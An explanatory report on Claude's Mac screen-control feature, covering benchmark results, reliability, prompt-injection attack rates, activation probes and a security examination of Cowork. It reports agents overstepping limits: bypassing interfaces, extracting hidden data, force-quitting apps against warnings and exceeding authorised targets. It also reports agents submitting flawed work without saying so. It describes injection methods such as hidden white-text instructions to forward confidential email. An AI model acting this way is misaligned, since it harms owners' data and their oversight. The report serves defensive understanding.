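XLANG Lab and its collaborators released a successor to OSWorld in June 2026. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) describes 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as the tasks in the original. In one, the agent has to read a company's expense rules, find receipts in an email account and charges in a bank account, and submit a claim through an old-fashioned web form. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the agent should claim.

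Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The strict score counts only tasks where the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for each one passed. An expense claim with the right total but a missing receipt could earn a high partial score even though the accounts department would reject it.

The table's results for version 2.0 come from *OSWORLD 2.0* and Steel.dev, and those for version 2.1 come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. "Offline" means the developer ran only the benchmark's offline subset.

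| Version and conditions | Model | Partial | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, XLANG Lab's run | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.5% | 8.3% |
| 2.0, XLANG Lab's run | GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| 2.0, XLANG Lab's run | Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| 2.0, tasks and grading modified by Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| 2.0, offline, best of three runs | Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | Not listed |
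| 2.0, offline | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not listed |
| 2.1, offline | GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% | Not listed |
| 2.1, offline | Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5% | Not listed |
| 2.1, offline | Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% | Not listed |
| 2.1, offline | Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% | Not listed |
| 2.1, offline | Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% | Not listed |

Sonnet 4.6 matched people on the short tasks but fully completed only one long task in twelve. Later models improved quickly, though part of the apparent gain comes from the benchmark's change from version 2.0 to 2.1. Fable 5.1 scored 5.6 points higher on the offline part of version 2.1 than on version 2.0, and GPT-6 Astra scored 6.9 points higher.

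The rows for version 2.1 are the newest, from November 2026, and Anthropic published all of them. They show Claude ahead of its rivals but leave out GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released the same month and presented in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as better at computer use. They are also partial scores, so a subscriber who wants finished work would learn more from the strict scores.

### From a benchmark to someone's Mac

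An OSWorld score is an average over tasks that the benchmark's designers chose. On a Mac, Claude controls the screen only when its other methods can't do the task. The tasks that subscribers need screen control for are therefore likely to be harder for Claude than the average OSWorld task, which uses popular programs such as Chrome and the free office suite LibreOffice.

Scripts also help an agent more on OSWorld than they would in many Mac apps. Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks needed only a terminal, and that an agent could do another 30% mostly with commands and short programs. Editing a spreadsheet this way is legitimate, but it shows little about how well Claude can click through a 3D printer's control panel. Fable 5's official score of 86% is better evidence of that skill, because the OSWorld team lists it among models that had no separate tool for running code, but Epoch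 AI saw models without such a tool install programming packages by themselves.

A test computer starts each task in a known state, while a Mac at home may be slow or in the middle of an update. XLANG Lab noticed that agents got different scores on faster and slower machines, partly because some programs had not finished loading when the test began.

Dong and colleagues found that on long tasks, planning mistakes and failures to check results outnumbered errors in carrying out an action, such as clicking in the wrong place. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports a similar finding from a task in which the agent had to add approved purchases to a workbook while coworkers' messages changed the rules. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed one person's approval. A Mac owner could easily overlook Opus's mistake because the finished file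 would look normal.

Tasks that people find easy can be hard for an agent. Of the tasks that a skilled person could finish in under half an hour, only 11% were easy for the five models compared, and 44% were hard. On a hotel-booking site, for example, a pop-up kept moving, so by the time the agent clicked where its screenshot had shown the close button, the button was somewhere else.

### Small errors over many steps

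Even a low rate of error adds up over a long task. Suppose a task takes 40 steps, Claude gets each one right 98% of the time, errors are independent, and Claude never corrects one. It finishes the whole task correctly with a probability of

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 45%.

At 99% per step, the result is

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67%.

An improvement that would be hard to notice in a single click thus raises the chance of finishing by half.

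Correction can do as much as accuracy. If Claude makes an error with probability *p* at each step and notices and repairs a share *c* of its errors, its chance of finishing *n* steps is

(1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ.

If Claude has a 2% chance of making an error at each of 40 steps, its chance of completing the task is 45% when no errors are repaired. Repairing half of them raises this to 67%, the same as halving the error rate, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 92%. This supports Anthropic's advice to check the screen after every step, although the checks take time and can't undo some actions, such as sending an email.

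Longer tasks leave little room for uncorrected errors. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 253 actions per task on OSWorld 2.0. To finish 90% of tasks that long, it could leave only about one error uncorrected in every 2,400 actions. In the runs that XLANG Lab analysed, agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes, and they sometimes noticed a problem but submitted the work anyway.

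Real errors aren't independent, however. If Opus 4.8 had an independent 54.8% chance of passing each checkpoint, it would almost never have passed 27 in a row, yet it fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. Its failures were concentrated in the tasks that were hard for it. The formula therefore helps show why length matters, but it can't predict whether Claude will complete a particular job.

The same caution applies to the second try that Anthropic mentions. If each attempt had a 67% chance of success and the two were independent, there would be an 89% chance that at least one worked. But if Claude failed because it misunderstood the request or can't operate the app, it will probably fail the same way again. The user also has to notice the first failure and undo whatever Claude left behind, such as a folder with only half its files renamed.

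### Tests on the Mac itself

There is much less evidence on how well screen control works for subscribers. Hu and colleagues tested the 2024 developer beta, in which Claude completed 16 of 20 tasks. Most accounts after the March launch came from enthusiasts who tried the feature for a day.

A writer on mejba.me had Claude open apps, find files, fill in forms and run calculations on a Mac, along with some tasks that seemed likely to break it. Some tasks worked "shockingly well" and others failed.

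The newsletter AI Business Insights relayed another user's tests from the first day, in which Claude sometimes lost track of which window it was in when a job moved between apps. In a sequence of more than 20 steps, it once failed at step 15 without reporting a problem. It could not handle login screens, CAPTCHAs, complicated dragging or anything that required speed.

The same user recommended starting a task and leaving, because Claude took over the whole machine. After a silent failure at step 15, someone who had left would have returned to an unfinished job or, worse, one that looked finished. The advice is reasonable for gathering information, which the user can check afterwards, but not for tasks where each step changes something.

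VibeCodeHQ cited MacStories' "50/50" estimate to support its cautious verdict on screen control, but that estimate was about Dispatch before Claude could use the screen.

In both these reports and the benchmarks, Claude had more trouble with long jobs and with jobs that required moving between apps. The reports are not enough to establish a success rate for March, and they predate the models that subscribers had by December.

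### Speed and cost

*OSWorld-Human* (2025), which its authors called the first in-depth study of how long computer-use agents take, tested leading agents on OSWorld and concluded that delays limited their practical use, especially for urgent or interactive work. A slow agent is frustrating when the user is waiting for it, though tolerable if they have gone out.

OpenAI's newer results are more encouraging. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra needed roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations based on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored higher. A skilled person's median on the full benchmark is about 96 minutes. The comparison with people is rough because OpenAI used only the offline subset and its agent left parts of many tasks undone, but a slow agent can evidently save time on a long job. For a two-minute job, writing the request and checking the result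 may take longer than doing the job by hand.

An agent can also save time by requesting several actions at once. When Opus 4.8 did this on OSWorld 2.0, it needed 103 rounds of observing and acting per task instead of about 190, and its strict score rose from 18.5% to 20.6%.

Long tasks use a lot of computing. XLANG Lab's average cost per task was about $22 with Sonnet 4.6 and $72 with Opus 4.8, both at the highest reasoning setting. Even the Sonnet figure is more than the price of a month of Claude Pro. Subscribers don't pay per task, but work like this would probably use up their limits quickly.

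*OS-Marathon* (2026) identified long, repetitive tasks as an ideal use for such agents and criticised existing benchmarks for concentrating on short ones. The photographer in Anthropic's launch video had this kind of task. Even a slow agent could save the photographer an evening, provided it handles the last picture as carefully as the first.

### Whether the same task works twice

An average score doesn't reveal whether Claude will repeat a success. Sonnet 4.6's 72.5% could mean that it always completes 72.5% of the tasks and always fails the rest. It could also mean that it has a 72.5% chance on every task, every time. Someone who needs the same report each weekday would notice the difference. In the first case, a report that worked on Monday would work all week. In the second, the chance of five good reports would be

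0.725⁵ ≈ 20%.

The truth presumably lies between these extremes, and finding it requires running the same task repeatedly. Developers seldom report results in a way that makes it easy to see. The official result for Fable 5 comes from a single run, so its listed standard deviation of zero is meaningless. Google reported the best of three runs for Gemini 4 Argon, while Anthropic averaged five runs for Claude Opus 5.

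Two results for Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 suggest how much scores can vary. Steel.dev lists a strict score of 31.4% from a run by Snorkel AI, a company that helped create the benchmark. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* gives 44.3% for the same model, with both runs at maximum effort and with several actions per request. A later version of the tasks or grading may explain the difference of about 14 of the 108 tasks, so it doesn't reliably show how much scores vary by chance. Snorkel AI's ranking also has Opus 5 scoring about four tasks lower at its second-highest effort setting than at the one below, which looks like ordinary variation between runs.

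For a recurring job, a subscriber's own trial is better evidence than any of these scores. Even after ten good runs in a row, the failure rate could still be about one in four, so it makes sense to keep checking the results for a while.

### Unwanted side effects

An agent can complete its task and still do damage elsewhere. XLANG Lab added checks for this to some OSWorld 2.0 tasks. In one, an agent uploaded a software project as requested but included a file containing a secret API key. In another, the agent saw that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, and filled the disk.

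The researchers also examined 216 runs, one by GPT-5.5 and one by Opus 4.7 on each of the 108 tasks. In about 33% of the tasks, the agents bypassed the interface a user would see. In about 14%, they extracted hidden data from an application. One agent repeatedly forced LibreOffice to quit and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. On a real Mac, the owner could lose unsaved work this way.

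Bypassing the interface is sometimes acceptable. Anthropic prefers that Claude use connectors rather than the screen, and few owners would object if Claude changed a file directly and got it right. They have more reason to object when an agent looks for a way around an obstacle without asking.

OpenAI has since tested whether its models stay within set limits when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards of the finished product, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement on OpenAI's own test, but the results can't be applied to Claude or to ordinary office work, where users rarely say what an agent must leave alone. For example, someone who asks Claude to mix a few audio files won't think to tell it not to fill the disk.

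## Prompt injection through the screen

The agents in those tests did damage even though nobody was trying to mislead them. A prompt injection attack is a deliberate attempt to mislead an agent. In February 2026, a month before screen control came out, Anthropic reported a test in which an attacker had 200 tries at each of several harmful goals. The attacker, working through the screen, got Claude Opus 4.6 to carry out more than half of the goals, even with safeguards on. Newer models resist these attacks much better, but most of the published figures for them come from browser tests.

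### Why Claude can't just ignore what it reads

Ordinary software keeps its instructions separate from the material it works on. If someone types "delete every file" into a spreadsheet cell, the program only displays the words. A language model instead turns the owner's request and the contents of the screen into numbers and processes them together. Markers in the input show which part came from the owner, and Claude is trained to give that part more authority, but a well-written passage on the screen can sometimes override this training.

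Screenshots make the distinction harder because they lack a connector's labels. In a picture of a Mail window, the sender's words, the app's own buttons and a notification are all pixels, so Claude has to work out from the layout who wrote what. An attacker can also design an image to look like a notice from the Mac.

Claude can't simply ignore all instructions on the screen, because its task often requires following them. Suppose the owner asks Claude to deal with an email from a client who wants to move a meeting to Thursday and get a list of the company's other clients. Both requests come in the same message, so Claude has to judge which of them the owner would approve. Office workers face a similar problem with fraudulent invoices, which some of them end up paying.

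The planted text may be invisible to the owner. Anthropic gives the example of a message that looks like a vendor inquiry but contains instructions in white text, telling Claude to forward confidential emails before drafting the replies the owner wanted. Screenshots give some protection, because they contain only what the display shows. But Claude may still be able to read small, faint print that a person would overlook, and an attacker has little need to hide the text if the owner is away from the Mac. Claude could also follow the attacker's instructions, finish the owner's task and report only that task, so the owner might never find out.

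### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

An attacker can steal information through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads text the attacker can write, and can send data out. An agent that reads strangers' websites inside an empty virtual machine has nothing worth stealing. If it has private files but never reads anything from outside, the attacker can't reach it. If it can't send anything out, it may be misled but can't leak the data.

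Anthropic uses a broader test with two conditions: Claude can read material from outside the owner's trusted sources, and it can take actions that could harm the owner. The test also covers sabotage, since an attacker who only wants to delete files doesn't need a way to send them anywhere.

On a Mac, approving Mail alone can supply all three, because app approval doesn't separate reading from sending. Several apps can also supply them together, as when Claude finds a file in Finder and sends it through Slack. The view-only limit on browsers closes one route for sending data out, but installing the Chrome extension reopens it. Soon after Cowork launched, and before Claude could use the screen, researchers demonstrated a theft of files from it.

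Anthropic points out that a single passage planted on a public web page can affect any agent that reads it. The attacker therefore doesn't have to choose a victim, and even a low success rate may be profitable because the attacker writes the text only once.

### Training Claude to recognise attacks

Anthropic trains Claude with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and receives rewards for good ones. According to Anthropic, Claude encounters planted instructions in simulated web content and receives a reward for identifying them and refusing to comply, even when they sound official or urgent. The company collects attacks from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to a library that it uses to train later models and detectors.

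This gives Claude a general sense of what an attack looks like, but there is some evidence that safety training carries over imperfectly to work on a screen. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic had the earlier Opus 4.5 review internal test results and reports about the new model. Opus 4.5 concluded that the safeguards were "meaningfully less robust" in computer use than in direct conversation, and Anthropic called the assessment largely fair. That finding concerned harmful requests from users, but resistance to planted instructions seems likely to have the same weakness, since both depend on Claude recognising harm in a series of clicks.

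### How activation scanning works

At launch, Anthropic promised to scan Claude's activations for signs of prompt injection. It does this with probes, small classifiers that take the model's internal numbers as their input instead of the text itself. Developers generally build one as follows:

1. They collect examples that contain planted instructions, along with similar examples that don't.
2. They run the model on all of them and record its activations.
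3. They train the probe to tell the two groups apart by those numbers.
4. In use, the probe gives new material a score, and a score above a chosen threshold raises an alarm.

The simplest kind of probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ.

Here *a* stands for the activations and *w* for the weights learned in training. This takes very little extra computation, because the model has to compute its activations anyway. A second language model that reads everything Claude reads could also catch attacks, but it might almost double the computation.

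In 2024, Anthropic published research that tested such probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave when a certain trigger appeared. The researchers built the probes from simple pairs of examples. In one pair, a person asks the model whether it is doing something dangerous, and the model answers "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. The difference in activations between the two versions was enough to detect when the model was about to misbehave. The probes scored above 99% on a measure called AUROC, meaning that a randomly chosen dangerous case got a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99% of the time.

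Those results don't transfer directly to Claude on a Mac. The researchers had trained the bad behaviour into the models, which may have left an unusually clear signal, and they were looking for a model's own misbehaviour, not a stranger's text. Anthropic has published less about how it builds the probes in its products. It explained in its August 2026 account of the Chrome extension that these probes scan tool results, meaning the pages, emails or other material that Claude's tools return. When a probe raises an alarm, Claude receives a warning to treat the material with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user. The alarm doesn't stop Claude, so the outcome still depends on how Claude responds.

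### Missed attacks and false alarms

Probes learn from known attacks, so they can miss new ones. Two of Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 4.5 illustrate the problem. In November 2025, Anthropic found that its improved safeguards, which included better classifiers, cut the attacks' success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%. In August 2026, it reported another test of the same model, which used stronger attacks from professional testers and differed in other ways. The best safeguards from November 2025 cut the success rate only from 17.6% to 16.7%.

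Detectors also raise false alarms, which can easily outnumber the correct ones because real attacks are rare. Suppose Claude takes a million screenshots, ten of them contain an attack, and the detector catches nine. If it also flags 0.15% of the harmless screenshots, it raises about 1,500 false alarms, or about 167 for every attack it catches. An owner who kept getting questions about ordinary emails would soon stop reading the questions.

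Anthropic says the updated safeguards it introduced with Opus 4.6 produced 15 times fewer false alarms in real use, which would leave about 100 in the example above. The new safeguards may miss slightly more attacks. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in one of 389 browser scenarios with the old safeguards and in three with the new ones. That difference could be chance, but a detector that raises fewer alarms will often miss more attacks. Anthropic's choice was probably sensible for a consumer product.

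### Attack rates for the models of March 2026

Anthropic publishes its attack rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The table gives its February figures for Opus 4.6, the current Opus model when screen control came out. Shade, an automated system from the security company Gray Swan, carried out the attacks in the coding and screen tests, refining them as it went. Anthropic used its own attacker in the browser test. Extended thinking means the model reasons at length before it acts.

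| Setting | Attempts allowed | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, extended thinking | 1 | 17.8% | 9.7% |
| Screen, extended thinking | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Screen, standard thinking | 1 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Screen, standard thinking | 200 | 85.7% | 64.3% |
| Browser, standard thinking | 10 per scenario | 2.83% of scenarios | 0.77% of scenarios |
| Code, either kind of thinking | 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

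Subscribers could also use the smaller Sonnet 4.6. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of a later system card, reports that a single attack through the screen succeeded against this model 12.0% of the time with extended thinking and 14.4% without. Safeguards were apparently off, since the digest's figures for Opus 4.6 match the "off" column above.

Opus 4.6 was by far the most vulnerable to prompt injection when it used the screen. Some of the gap comes from the tests, because each setting had its own scenarios and Anthropic had just made the screen test harder. Attacks in the old version had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, so Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker. With standard thinking and no safeguards, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 0.29% of the time with the old attacker and 20.0% with the new one, so an attack rate is hard to interpret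 without a description of the attacker.

Anthropic adds that the screen test exaggerates the danger, since real attackers would usually have a harder time. The test's attacker had optimised its methods against Claude, the scenarios were simple, and Claude could always find the planted text. This caveat is fair, but the test also leaves out real attackers' main advantage, the number of people who might read the text.

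The screen test was also small. All its figures for 200 attempts are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests it had only 14 goals, or perhaps 28. With 14, the difference between 64.3% and 57.1% is a single goal. The figures are good evidence that a determined attacker could often succeed in March 2026, but they don't establish whether extended thinking helped.

### Where the figure of 1% comes from

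In November 2025, four months before the Mac feature launched, Anthropic published a post on Opus 4.5's defences. It reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in the Chrome extension with the improved safeguards on, which is the source of the often-cited rate of about 1% for Claude. Anthropic's chart shows 1.9% to 2.4% for the other models under the same conditions.

In that test, an automated attacker combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic counted only the attacks that Claude encountered when it calculated the success rate. Each model faced roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attacks under each condition, so 1.4% is about 31 to 45 successful attacks.

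The figure is therefore the average success rate of a single attack, not the chance that an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds at least once. It also doesn't apply to screen control. The nearest equivalent for the screen comes from a harder test, in which a single attempt against Opus 4.6 with safeguards on succeeded about 10% of the time.

Anthropic's earlier browser figures were much higher. When it began the Chrome pilot in August 2025, safeguards cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2% when Claude worked without asking the user for confirmation. Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and could hardly imagine when releasing such a tool would be a good idea. Anthropic didn't recommend running Claude without confirmation at the time, and by default Claude asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data.

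### What happens after a hundred attempts

A small chance grows with repetition. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With the unrounded 1.4%, the result is about 76%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic's own tests show how much this matters. The table compares the formula's predictions with what testers measured. The Gray Swan figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

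| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark, Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Browser, Opus 4.5, safeguards off | 5.06% | 10 | 40.5% | 16.2% |
| Screen, Opus 4.6, safeguards on | 9.7% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 57.1% |

The measured 63% in the second row matches the result of the 1% calculation only by coincidence.

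In every row the formula predicts more success than the attacker had, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt works 10% of the time in a tenth of situations and never works in the rest, so that the average is 1%. An attacker who makes 100 attempts will almost certainly succeed in a vulnerable situation and always fail in the others. Across all situations, the chance of at least one success is then about 10%, instead of the 63% the formula predicts.

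Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. Shade learns from its failures, so its fiftieth attempt may be better than its first. A criminal with a Claude subscription can practise the same way at home, without the victim seeing the failed attempts. Anthropic can train its detectors on the attacks it notices, which makes old attacks less useful.

When 100 subscribers' agents read the same planted passage, the outcomes are linked, because a passage that fools Claude on one Mac has a good chance of fooling it on the next. At an average success rate of 1%, the attacker can expect one success but may well get none or a dozen. The formula is a useful warning against treating 1% as negligible, but it can't give the risk to a particular owner.

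### Tests from outside Anthropic

Gray Swan's benchmark is the best outside check on these figures. Gray Swan developed it with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Thousands of skilled testers wrote attacks in an open competition, and Gray Swan chose those that had worked against several models. The attackers' goals include getting an agent to reveal confidential information or make an unauthorised payment.

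Anthropic can't see the test's scenarios or its models' answers, so it can't train Claude on them. On the February version, which had 19 scenarios, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 14.8% of cases without extended thinking and 21.7% with it. Anthropic could not explain why extended thinking made the model easier to attack, and its other tests did not show the same effect.

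Even on this benchmark, scores from different reports need to be compared with care. The February card gives 16.5% for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts, down from the 63% reported three months earlier. In the meantime, Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected grading errors. Anthropic had also stopped reporting attacks by a malicious user and now counted only those planted in outside material, which may explain part of the drop.

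Claude did better than its rivals. In the 2025 results, The Decoder reported attack success rates as high as 92% for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. In a later round with 14 models, the digest puts Claude Mythos Preview at 4.8% after 100 attempts and the weakest Gemini model at 75.6%. For Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan reported results after 15 attempts, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives 2.0% for that model and 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

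These tests are only partly independent, because Gray Swan is Anthropic's research partner and supplies the attacker for Anthropic's own screen and coding tests. The benchmark also covers agents that use tools through text. It supports Anthropic's claim that Claude has become harder to mislead, but offers little evidence about how well Claude resists attacks while clicking through a Mac app.

### The newest models

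The next table collects later results from Anthropic's tests. A dash marks a detail that does not accompany the figure.

| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Screen | 1 | Off | About 0.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser | – | On | Under 0.08% |
| Fable 5 | Code | 200 per scenario | – | 0.41% |
| Opus 5 | Browser, stronger attacks | – | Off | 3.8% |
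| Opus 5 | Browser, stronger attacks | – | On | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Browser, stronger attacks | – | On | 0.3% |

The first row is the most relevant to screen control. Mythos Preview's rate was about a fortieth of Opus 4.6's, but Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. For the models that subscribers could use, the system cards' summaries contain comparisons but no rates. In June, Anthropic placed Fable 5's underlying model between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on computer-use safety. Anthropic later listed computer use among the areas where Opus 5's resistance to injection had improved most over Opus 4.8's. Screen control has therefore very probably become safer since March, but these comparisons don't show by how much.

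A low success rate for one attempt also doesn't rule out a high risk from a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, a 0.4% chance of success on each would give a 55% chance of at least one success in 200. The real figure is probably much lower, for the reasons above, but Opus 4.6's results show that the success rate over many attempts can be far higher than the rate for one.

Digital Applied (2026) gives the coding figure of 2.09% for Opus 4.8 on the same test. Opus 4.6 had scored 0% on coding in February. Anthropic may have made this test harder as well, or the newer models may have been slightly easier to mislead, so it isn't safe to compare the February and June figures.

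Most of the encouraging results come from browser tests. The "under 0.08%" figure for Opus 4.8 is from Anthropic's safety guide to the Chrome extension and is based on an internal test that combines known techniques. Opus 5 then had a rate of zero in 129 browser scenarios, although with a sample that small the true rate could still be about 2%. The result led The Decoder to suggest that Anthropic might have solved the problem. On the stronger attacks that Anthropic described in August, Opus 5 without safeguards failed 3.8% of the time, so the perfect score partly reflected the limits of the test. By then, Anthropic had retired its original browser test because no attack in it worked on its newest models.

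With safeguards on, no attack in the stronger test succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5. The 0.3% for Fable 5 consisted entirely of cases Anthropic considered low-severity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model. The gap between them is therefore probably due to chance. All these figures predate Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November.

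Besides probes, the safeguards in the August test included the extension's classifier that compares actions with the user's request. This classifier can stop Claude from forwarding an email even if the probe missed planted text that misled Claude. On its help page for screen control, Anthropic promises a scan for signs of prompt injection but doesn't mention such a comparison, so the near-zero browser results may not apply when Claude is clicking in Mail.

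### A lower risk, but not zero

Anthropic has consistently described its defences as incomplete. When it published the 1% figure, it wrote that this "still represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent was immune. In its current guide to Cowork, it warns that the chances of an attack are "still non-zero". OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. Both companies have a commercial interest in sounding more confident, which makes these admissions easier to believe.

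A Mac owner's risk depends on how often Claude encounters attacks, how often those attacks succeed, and how much damage a success would do. The first figure is missing for ordinary subscribers. Claude may never encounter planted text while renaming photographs, but having it answer emails from the public every day gives attackers regular opportunities.

Owners can't change how often Claude resists prompt injection except by choosing a newer model, but they can limit what a successful attack could reach. For a task that involves strangers' text, it helps not to approve apps that also hold private files. If the email service offers a read-only connector, using it to sort an inbox is safer than letting Claude use Mail on the screen.

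## What examination of the Mac app and reported accidents showed

Cowork's virtual machine was Anthropic's main way of limiting what a misled Claude could reach. In March 2026, Pluto Security investigated how the Mac app worked by reading its log files, extracting and studying its code, opening the virtual machine's disk image and following sessions from start to deletion. The researchers also gave Cowork commands to see which ones failed.

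This method reveals a lot about what happens on the Mac but little about Anthropic's servers. Pluto Security also left out of its published findings several security problems that it was still discussing with Anthropic.

### Inside the virtual machine

The virtual machine ran Ubuntu, a version of Linux, with four processor cores and 4 GB of memory. Each session had its own user account on it, and the app reformatted the session disk whenever the machine started.

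The simulated computer had few internal restrictions, and its firewall had no rules. The service that managed Cowork's work, coworkd, ran as root, the account with full control of a Linux system, and Anthropic had turned off the usual protections for such a service. An attacker who took over coworkd would therefore control the whole simulated computer, and only its outer boundary would protect the Mac.

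Anthropic had designed it this way. In its May account of how it contains Claude, the company listed six isolation mechanisms, two of which would still work if Claude gained root access inside the machine. Anthropic relied on those two, so it kept the other four minimal. The design is sensible if the outer boundary holds, but other researchers got past that boundary in July.

### Three controls on network traffic

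A program inside the virtual machine faced three controls when it tried to reach the internet:

1. Software called gVisor stopped it from opening a network connection directly.
2. The program could instead use a proxy, an intermediary that forwards requests. For traffic to Anthropic's own API, the proxy also decrypted the request and encrypted it again.
3. Another proxy, on the Mac, compared the destination with a list of approved domains and blocked the rest.

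Pluto Security confirmed the first and third by trying to reach sites that weren't on the list. Approved sites included GitHub and two large collections of programming packages. The proxies checked only the destination of traffic to these sites and couldn't read its contents. An earlier version of Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* had stated that Anthropic could inspect all the encrypted traffic.

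Pluto Security reported that the decrypting proxy ran on the Mac, while Anthropic wrote that it ran inside the virtual machine. Pluto Security's own evidence fits Anthropic's version better, because the proxy's certificates carried coworkd's name. The location matters because an attacker with root access could probably tamper with a proxy inside the virtual machine.

Web search bypassed all three controls because Anthropic's servers handled the queries. In a follow-up guide for companies, Pluto Security advised administrators to turn it off unless an approved task needed it.

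### The browser and the screen

Claude's browser and screen tools worked outside the virtual machine, so the network controls didn't apply to them either. If Claude attached a file to a message in Mail, for example, Mail would send it over the Mac's ordinary connection.

The Chrome extension put Claude's tabs in a separate group, but they shared the owner's cookies, so the separation was only visual. Claude could also run JavaScript in any page it had open. The extension removed most invisible text when it extracted a page's contents, which helped protect against hidden instructions, but Claude could still read instructions in an image from a screenshot.

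Pluto Security called browser automation "arguably Cowork's highest-risk capability" in its guide for companies, whose plans didn't include screen control. The ranking therefore doesn't settle whether browser automation is riskier than screen control for an individual subscriber.

### Features Anthropic can switch remotely

The app also contained feature flags, which are settings that Anthropic can change from its servers. Pluto Security counted 174 of them in one file. During the study, the flag for computer use changed from off to on without an app update. Related flags included "clipboardGuard", "screenshotFilter" and "sparkle-hedgehog", though the purpose of the last was unclear.

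If somebody finds a serious flaw in screen control, Anthropic can use a remote switch to disable it immediately instead of waiting for every subscriber to install an update. But Anthropic could also turn off a protection this way, and the owner couldn't tell from the app's version number. Two Macs with the same version may behave differently, so an outside test applies only to the settings at the time of the test.

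Pluto Security criticised two of the settings. One blocked a list of particular communication plugins, so Claude could use any new plugin until Anthropic added it to the list. The other turned off warnings about destructive commands inside the virtual machine. Such a command would do little harm to the machine's temporary disk, but it could damage the owner's real folders, which were connected to the machine.

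### Records that survived deletion

The app kept a transcript of each session on the Mac, with every tool call, its result and Claude's written reasoning. It also saved the screenshots as separate images.

When the researchers deleted a session, the app removed those images but left the transcripts of child sessions, which Dispatch starts for individual tasks. Those transcripts came to 3.5 MB in the test and could contain copies of screenshots. The main log kept the user's messages from every session, deleted or not. If someone asked Claude from a phone to summarise a medical letter and then deleted the task, the text of the letter could still be on the disk.

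Pluto Security also objected that the files' permissions let any account or program read them. This is probably less serious than it sounds, because macOS normally blocks other accounts from a user's Library folder, where the session files were stored, and programs the owner runs could usually read the files even with stricter permissions. The incomplete deletion is worse because the owner has reason to believe the material is gone.

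The logs were useful because an investigator might have had nothing else to examine. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* confirmed that Cowork activity still didn't appear in the company's audit logs. Anthropic has since begun recording Cowork sessions from the web and phones in a system that businesses can search, according to its safety guide.

In *Get started with Claude Cowork*, Anthropic promises to delete current tasks' data from its servers within 30 days. This doesn't cover old files on a Mac. Owners who used Cowork before October can look for those files in the "local-agent-mode-sessions" folder, inside Claude's folder in Application Support.

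### What Pluto Security praised

Pluto Security judged the app favourably overall, crediting Anthropic with "serious engineering investment". It praised the layered network controls, the separate request for each folder and the fresh certificate the proxy used each time the machine started. It also approved of settings that made the app harder to tamper with.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the study. In its May account, the company explained why the virtual machine had so few internal restrictions, but not why transcripts remained after deletion. It is unclear whether Anthropic has fixed that fault.

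### Files taken from Cowork in January

The network controls had failed once before Pluto Security examined them. Two days after Cowork's release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could steal a user's documents. Willison (2026), writing under the same title, linked to the report on 14 January and called the method "a creative workaround".

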